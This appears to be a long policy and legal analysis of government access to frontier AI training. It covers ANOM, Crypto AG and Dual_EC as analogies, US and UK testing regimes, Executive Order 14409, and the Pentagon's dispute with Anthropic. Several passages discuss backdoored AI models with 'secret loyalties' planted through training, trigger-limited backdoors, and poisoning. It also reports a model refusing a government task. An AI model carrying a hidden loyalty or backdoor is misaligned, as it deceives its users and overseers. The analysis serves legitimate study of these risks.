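*What Remains of the Ordre Public in Transnational Surveillance* discusses two 2025 decisions in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice and Federal Constitutional Court allowed prosecutors to use ANOM messages against defendants, despite secrecy about the messages' source. The judges largely followed their reasoning in earlier cases about phone networks that European police had infiltrated, although this time the FBI was responsible and much of the background remained deliberately obscure. The secrecy must have made it harder for defendants to challenge how the evidence was gathered.

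U.S. prosecutors charged 17 people with racketeering for distributing ANOM phones, although the sellers did not know the FBI was behind the phones. A defence lawyer quoted by Courthouse News argued that ANOM itself was the criminal enterprise, which would mean the government had been running it. *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, reports that all eight people extradited pleaded guilty, so no jury decided the point in their cases.

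### What the agencies gained, and who paid

The agencies can make a serious case that some of these operations were useful. ANOM led to more than 800 arrests by June 2021 and eventually to about 1,200. The GPDel knew of specific cases in which Swiss authorities and the army had benefited greatly from breaking Crypto AG's weak machines. Knowing how to break them also helped Swiss specialists find and repair faults in equipment that their own government used. Swissinfo reports that the machines also produced intelligence that affected the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 and a later hostage case in Libya. There seems to be no comparable public account of what the NSA gained from Dual_EC.

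The operation had to stay secret from its targets, because nobody would knowingly buy a cipher machine from the CIA. But that doesn't explain why Swiss intelligence also kept the secret from its own minister and from a parliamentary body that handles classified information.

| | Dual_EC | Crypto AG | ANOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inside knew? | NIST staff knew that a hidden key was possible, but thought it unlikely. | Some senior managers. | The owner. The sellers charged in the US did not. |
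| Who approved? | NIST approved the standard. Who at the NSA approved a hidden key is not public. | The CIA and the BND. Swiss intelligence chiefs joined in without asking ministers. | The FBI and US prosecutors, with a Lithuanian court order. |
| Who found out afterwards? | NIST and the public, from leaked documents in 2013. | The Swiss minister in 2019 and the public in 2020, after press investigations. | The public, when police made mass arrests in 2021. Lithuania's role leaked later. |
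| What harm reached bystanders? | Weaker security for users of the default values. Attackers exploited the same design at Juniper. | Iran jailed a salesman. Successor companies lost their general export licences for a year. | Unclear. US prosecutors say that the network helped criminals traffic drugs. |
| What reform followed? | NIST changed how it writes standards and credits the NSA. | The cabinet agreed to set criteria for what it must be told. | None from the German rulings, which upheld the use of the evidence. |

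The harm from Dual_EC is hard to measure. Ron Rivest, a cryptographer on the NIST panel, thought the algorithm itself might have harmed few users, but the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. Other standards that the NSA had helped write now needed review.

### How far the comparison with AI training goes

Dual_EC is the closest parallel to an outside agency influencing AI training. The NSA did not have to break into RSA or any other supplier, because the suppliers trusted NIST and NIST trusted the NSA. An AI developer that accepts a dataset, a safety filter or classified security advice from a government would be in a similar position. CAISI, the US testing body, is itself part of NIST. A developer would do better to ask whether to accept something that could contain a hidden key than whether it believes the key is there. NIST staff later wished they had asked the first question.

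Crypto AG more closely matches the case where a company's leaders know about an agency's role but its staff and customers do not. It also shows that a supplier can give different customers different products. An AI developer could do the same with a separate copy of a model, or with a backdoor that works only on one foreign ministry's software. Secretly owning a leading AI developer would be much harder than owning a small engineering firm, given the money and publicity involved, but an agency might need only a few cooperative managers.

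Tampering with an AI model would be harder to expose than tampering with any of these products. Dual_EC's design was public, so researchers could spot the possible key by studying the mathematics. At Juniper, a single changed number revealed the tampering, but ordinary training changes all of a model's weights.

On the other hand, a change to a model may not last. Q stayed in place until someone replaced it, but further training can weaken a backdoor, as it did in one of the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues. An agency might have to repeat its work for each new model, which would involve more people and more risk.

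In all three cases the aim was to read messages. A model with a secret loyalty could instead give bad advice or write faulty code for people who were never targets. If the loyalty needs no trigger, there is no key to limit whom it affects. The FBI could confine ANOM mainly to criminals by choosing who sold it, but a leading AI model has users of every kind.

Courts examined ANOM because prosecutors wanted to use its messages as evidence and so had to defend how they had obtained them. An agency that changed a model to influence a foreign government would have no such reason to go before a judge.

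## What access to AI models do governments have now?

US and British officials test many of the leading AI models before release, mostly because the developers agree to it. Companies and agencies have described officials having access to finished or nearly finished models and their safeguards, but none has described officials routinely reading training data, code or logs. US officials have also used export controls and private requests to hold models back, and they have kept most of their testing rules secret.

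### The CAISI agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to NIST, the institute's parent body, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

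Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, by which time CAISI had renegotiated its two older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of what testers receive. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want these versions because a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do if someone got around the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, presumably so that officials can use classified information when they question a model.

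Other agencies take part through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its founding members in November 2024 included the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The NSA could therefore take part in this testing well before the president gave it a formal role in 2026.

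CAISI has few resources for its job. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise its findings, while others think it could bring CAISI more influence and money.

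The reason for the silence is not entirely clear. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, a brief report on an investment site, attributes the silence to an instruction from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Department had already removed a web page about the May agreements without explanation, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

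### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on voluntary agreements. AISI says OpenAI and Anthropic have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to the company's systems "at various stages of model development". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, this access included early safeguards and data about classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse.

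Developers can also withhold access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, reportedly without letting Britain's AISI test it first. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about that time.

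The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute with no power to insist on testing "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The European Union, by contrast, has some legal powers to demand access.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump ordered a second channel for US access on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up. They had to consult NIST, which did not lead the work.

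Under clause 3(a), officials must build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate", so the NSA could designate a model without fully explaining why. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological weapon or because it had a secret loyalty.

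Clause 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework with three parts. First, a developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. This part of the order could reach furthest into training, because officials would need to know something about the unfinished model to answer. The order does not list what the developer should show them.

Next, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum period. The partners might operate power grids or other critical infrastructure, so the 30 days could end well before the public gets the model.

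This access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework. A limit on use, for example, could stop the NSA from searching a model for weaknesses to exploit later, and a nondisclosure term could bind the agency, the company or both.

Finally, the developer and the government can choose a model's early users together. This gives officials a say in who receives it first, but no express power to change it.

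Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because agencies keep any powers they already have, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of clause 3(c) alone if its voluntary review became compulsory in practice.

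### The government holds back two companies' models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, essentially its restricted Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use, and there were reports that users could override those safeguards. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to prevent any foreign national from using Fable 5. The controls also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals, so it disabled the affected models worldwide.

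Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Between those dates, it worked with the company to strengthen security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). HSF Kramer describes the controls as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The firm notes that Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with it to reduce the risks. That cooperation did not protect the company from the controls, but the firm suggests that cooperating may end such controls faster than litigation.

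OpenAI had intended to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June but, without any public order, began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had requested this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes their statements and an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" on 8 July. OpenAI released the model widely the next day. Google also gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that summer.

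### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public could not read the framework.

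The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, replied in general terms that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Developers outside the process may not know whether a model they are training will count as covered.

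The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown to outsiders, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI because its access could depend on rules that Britain has not seen.

The White House told leading developers that the testing programme would not cover models released with public weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. A government would find these models the hardest to withdraw, because anyone can keep a copy.

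### The NSA's growing role

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that the agency wants "access to all the models" on the market. He was talking partly about buying and using AI. ExecutiveGov lists several forms such access could take, including a service that the company hosts and a model installed in a government-controlled environment. Installing a model could put a copy of its weights on government machines, which a hosted service need not do. Kosiba did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

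*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reports that the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name them or explain what rejection involved. They may include the ones from June, but if officials have privately rejected others, the testing is less voluntary than the order implies.

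The same report says the administration also asked AI companies to pause some of their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. It is unclear whether all the companies paused this work. Their progress was a good reason for concern, but the NSA has a double interest because it both breaks and protects codes. In the Dual_EC case, NIST deferred to the NSA partly because it lacked specialists of its own. CAISI now has few resources to check the NSA's judgement.

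As far as is publicly known, officials gained no new power to inspect models in the autumn, although there were new bodies and promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. They promised to monitor their models during training and to let independent evaluators check their controls. The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

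On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office oversees the NSA. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will recommend within 120 days what role the government should have in overseeing AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that nothing released at the launch gave the force authority to enforce the accord.

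### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions together amount to licensing, although no single one does. In its view, the administration now sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public can use them, all without explicit authority from Congress. HSF Kramer argues more narrowly that although the framework may be voluntary on its face, the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out risky.

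The White House says developers cooperate voluntarily, and the order's text supports this, since no clause forbids a company to release a model that the NSA hasn't examined. There is also no public example of the government punishing a company simply for declining a test. The Center for American Progress presents the action against Anthropic as a warning to companies that don't comply, but Anthropic had given officials a preview, and the stated reason for the controls was that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The think tank accepts that the action may have been legitimate, though it distrusts an administration that was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of the company's models.

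"De facto licensing" fairly describes OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, because the company waited for official approval that no published rule required. The term describes the whole system less accurately, because nobody outside it knows how often officials object or whether a developer has ever ignored them. A formal licensing law would normally give developers published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. Without one, companies have more legal freedom but less protection if officials decide to stop a launch.

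### How far does access reach into training?

Governments' documented access to training is more limited than that of some private evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside groups that study AI models. Depending on the evaluation, these groups can see checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

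| Part of the training pipeline | US and British testing bodies | OpenAI's private evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Yes, including versions with reduced safeguards at CAISI | Yes |
| Safeguards | Some non-public tools, details and classifier data | Monitoring systems and records of interventions |
| Earlier versions of a model | Anthropic has given access at various stages of development | Checkpoints |
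| Training data | No public record of access | Yes, if the evaluation needs it |
| Source code | No public record of access | Yes, if the evaluation needs it |
| Training in progress | No public record of direct access | Goodfire will analyse models during training runs |

Officials may have seen these things without any public record of it, since the agreements allow classified testing and the framework is secret. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the programme may face "more probing questions" about model architecture and training data, though answering a question about the data is very different from handing over the dataset. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

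US agencies have begun to ask for more information about training incidents. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. The practices include preserving the weights and training environment as far as an investigation requires, and sharing information about incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

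These reports would probably miss the kind of tampering a government might carry out. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies count an action as "instructed" if it comes from an intentionally backdoored model. Finding a state's backdoor would therefore not by itself be a "control incident" that a developer had to report, although cybersecurity laws might still require a report.

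### When testing changes the model

If an official finds a prompt that makes a model help with a cyberattack, the developer can add similar prompts to its fine-tuning data or train a classifier to block them. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as a purpose of the CAISI agreements, and eWeek reports that Anthropic has changed its defences in response to findings from CAISI and AISI. Such changes count as training influence even when they are sensible.

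Officials sometimes help build the safeguard too. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear questions. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that Anthropic runs the classifier on real Claude conversations. The classifier is separate from the model, so it need not change Claude's weights. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers, which could spread one agency's influence across the industry.

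Test data could have a similar effect. Microsoft agreed to develop shared datasets with US government scientists for testing its models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. There is no evidence that Microsoft trains on these datasets. But if a developer repeatedly adjusts a model to do better on a test, whoever wrote the test helps shape the model, even if the questions never enter the training data.

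Government feedback is harder for a company to refuse when a release depends on it. Anthropic strengthened its models' security while export controls were in force, so it could hardly treat the government's concerns as optional. Thirty days is probably too short to retrain a leading model from scratch, but it may be enough for more fine-tuning or a new filter. The request to pause work on encryption could have an earlier effect if it stopped a company from training models to be better at that work.

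Anthropic announced its work with the NNSA, so that influence was not covert. It would have been covert if an official had asked for the change during a secret review and a nondisclosure term had stopped the company from telling its users. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" the administration making unconstitutional demands about a model's content in this way, but cites no case of this. Outsiders can do little to check whether it has happened, because the framework is unpublished and CAISI no longer releases its findings.

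## Can the US government order a developer to open or change its training?

The US government can probably order AI developers to report on their training, as it did in 2023, but it has no clear power to order them to change how they train. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply its Claude models without restrictions on military use. The Pentagon excluded the company from defence work instead, so no court has ruled on whether the threat was lawful.

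Congress wrote all the relevant laws for other purposes, and courts have hardly tested them on AI. The table gives their likely reach.

| Power | Original purpose | Observing training | Changing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Learning what industry can produce for national defence | Yes, through reports and probably inspections | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Directing contracts and supplies for national defence | Possibly, by ordering a model that the company already supplies | Doubtful |
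| Supply chain laws | Keeping dangerous suppliers out of government systems | No | No, though exclusion puts pressure on a company |
| All Writs Act | Helping courts carry out their orders | Only for evidence in a particular case | Unlikely |
| CALEA | Making phone networks possible to wiretap | No | No |
| Section 702 | Collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | Only a target's own communications | Probably not |

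### The power to demand information

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the information-gathering power in Title VII of the act to make AI companies report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though the power itself remained.

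On paper, Title VII lets officials inspect a company's records, premises and property and take sworn testimony, as well as require reports. An inspector could therefore ask to see training logs or code. However, the government must need the information to carry out the Act, for example to find out whether an industry can meet defence needs. Title VII also doesn't let officials control what the company does next, so an inspector who found a worrying dataset could not use this power to have it removed.

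### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could choose and attack targets by themselves. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Lin found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

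In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

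Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would immediately designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. It might instead use the DPA to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

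Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by then.

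### Could the Pentagon have forced Anthropic to retrain Claude?

The threat probably referred to Title I of the DPA. The government regularly uses Title I to move its orders, including orders for software, to the front of a supplier's queue. It also lets the president make companies accept contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

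In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, published the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the answer depends on whether the government is demanding a new product or an existing one on new terms. Rozenshtein later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but in this analysis he gives the government's arguments a good deal of weight.

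If the Pentagon had wanted the same Claude model without the contractual limits, it could have argued that it was asking for an existing product on new terms, and that Title I lets the president set those terms. Anthropic could have replied that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Lin's later finding that the limits were purely contractual also helps the government, because removing them would not have changed the model.

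If the Pentagon had instead wanted Anthropic to train Claude to do things it currently refuses to do, it would have been asking for something that did not yet exist. The Northern District of California found that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software and that Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one, which makes a retrained Claude look like a new product. The government could argue that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and that another version would not be so new because Anthropic already makes special models for national security customers.

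It is unclear whether Title I covers new products. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly.

A Commerce Department regulation seems to support Baker's narrower reading. It lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A company can also reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, which might protect Anthropic's usage limits as well as its training. But the Commerce Department can override these exceptions, and could do so in a deliberate confrontation.

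Anthropic could also have relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to find vast powers in vague statutes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. Three justices relied on this doctrine and found no exception for national security statutes, as Endrias and Rozenshtein note. The government would answer that Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct industry. That answer is good if the government wants faster delivery of a product, but much less convincing if it wants to change a model's values, which Congress could hardly have had in mind in 1950.

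The government might well have obtained the existing Claude on new terms, but it would probably have struggled to compel retraining. Anthropic would still have had to act quickly, because disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected the company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary halt, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

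Both DPA powers are due to expire on 11 December 2026. They were going to lapse on 30 September, but Congress extended them in a stopgap funding act. The act became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A few parts of the DPA have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains, but these powers are not among them. A House bill would extend the DPA for five years and amend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

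If the powers lapse, a president could not easily replace them by claiming a general duty to protect the country. President Harry Truman tried something similar in 1952, when he seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

### The supply chain designation in court

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose technology might endanger its systems. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function with malicious intent, or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use.

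Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under both laws on 3 March 2026. No court had interpreted either law, and the government was not known to have designated an American company before. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin held that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had denied it a fair process before doing so. Lin also held that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct and gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

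The government had also abandoned most of its technical case. It no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into models the Pentagon was already using, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

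One of the government's remaining arguments was that Anthropic might secretly use training to alter a model before delivery so that it reflected the company's own moral views, whatever the contract said. That would be a secret loyalty to the developer, but any company that trains a model could create one. Lin pointed out that, on this argument, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

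The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude simply by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority read FASCSA as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority did not require Anthropic to have continuing access to the model. It was enough that the company had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk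 Designation Upheld* (2026).

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore fail when the military needed it. The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

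The majority had some evidence that Claude might refuse a government task, because it had already refused one. But the Northern District of California describes one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model, and says Anthropic promptly worked to fix it. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned that use, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

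Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed FASCSA to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's ruling, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The words "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" are broader than the wording of section 3252, which gives the majority's reading some support. But that reading covers a very wide range of ordinary conduct. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could designate any developer that does this. It would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but courts may defer heavily to those findings.

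| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and permanently blocked the actions it found unlawful |
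| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA designation, 2–1 |

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the department. On 13 October, it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

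Neither supply chain law lets the Pentagon inspect Anthropic's training or order the company to retrain Claude. But if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can lawfully exclude a developer because of how it trains its models. That gives the Pentagon considerable bargaining power over developers that want government business.

### The All Writs Act and the Apple cases

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the FBI needed the help.

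In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would make it easier to guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Apple objected that the law gave the court no such power, and that making its engineers write code was compelled speech. The FBI dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone.

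Meanwhile, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused to make Apple help unlock a phone in a drug case. The judge concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". Prosecutors appealed but withdrew the appeal when someone gave them the passcode. No appeals court decided whether courts can use the Act to make a company build a tool to defeat its own security.

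Rozenshtein considers these cases the closest analogy to forced retraining. The government would have a stronger position under the DPA, which expressly lets it compel companies to act, but judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

If a developer's training logs were evidence of a crime and investigators had a warrant for them, a court might use the All Writs Act to order the company to help find and read the right ones. The Act would not support a general inspection, because an order under it must assist a case or warrant.

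Changing a model would be much harder to justify. Suppose prosecutors wanted a developer to fine-tune a suspect's chatbot to coax out the names of accomplices. Like the software the FBI wanted from Apple, this would be a new product that the company did not want to make. It would also use the company's service against its customer. The burden could be substantial, since the developer would have to train the model, test it and keep the change from reaching other users.

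### Wiretap law and system design

By the early 1990s, police worried that they would be unable to tap digital phone networks. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telecommunications carriers to build networks on which they can carry out lawful wiretaps. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended this duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

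CALEA does not, however, authorise law enforcement agencies to require "any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations". They can require a carrier to be able to carry out wiretaps, but not to design its systems in a particular way to do so. The limit also protects providers of electronic communication services and makers of telecommunications equipment.

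CALEA probably doesn't require AI developers to build in a means of wiretapping. The law exempts "information services", which include generating, storing and processing information over a telecommunications network, and most chatbots fit that description well. The answer could be different for a developer that also ran its own phone service.

CALEA therefore gives police no power to dictate how a developer trains a model. Its ban on dictating design limits only what agencies can demand under CALEA, so it would not prevent the president from using the DPA to force retraining, if the DPA allows that. A developer could still cite the ban as evidence of what Congress intended. In the Brooklyn case, the judge relied partly on the fact that Congress had considered what help companies owe investigators and had not required the kind sought there.

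### Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government compel US companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence approve broad categories of surveillance for up to a year, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the rules for carrying it out. Officials can then send secret directives to "electronic communication service providers", which must either help or challenge the directives in that court.

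Many AI developers probably met this definition from the start. The definition includes companies that store or process data for the public over a network, and a developer that keeps its users' conversations does both. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, did not meet the definition, and a higher court agreed in 2023.

Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except businesses such as hotels and restaurants. The Justice Department said it would use the new wording only for the type of company involved in that case, but the statute does not contain this limit.

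For AI, the change matters most at firms that own data centres or rent out chips. An agency seeking a foreign target's conversations with a chatbot might be able to direct the data centre to help instead of the developer. The developer might then never learn of the directive, and so be unable to contest it. If the developer had encrypted the conversations, the data centre's access would be of limited use.

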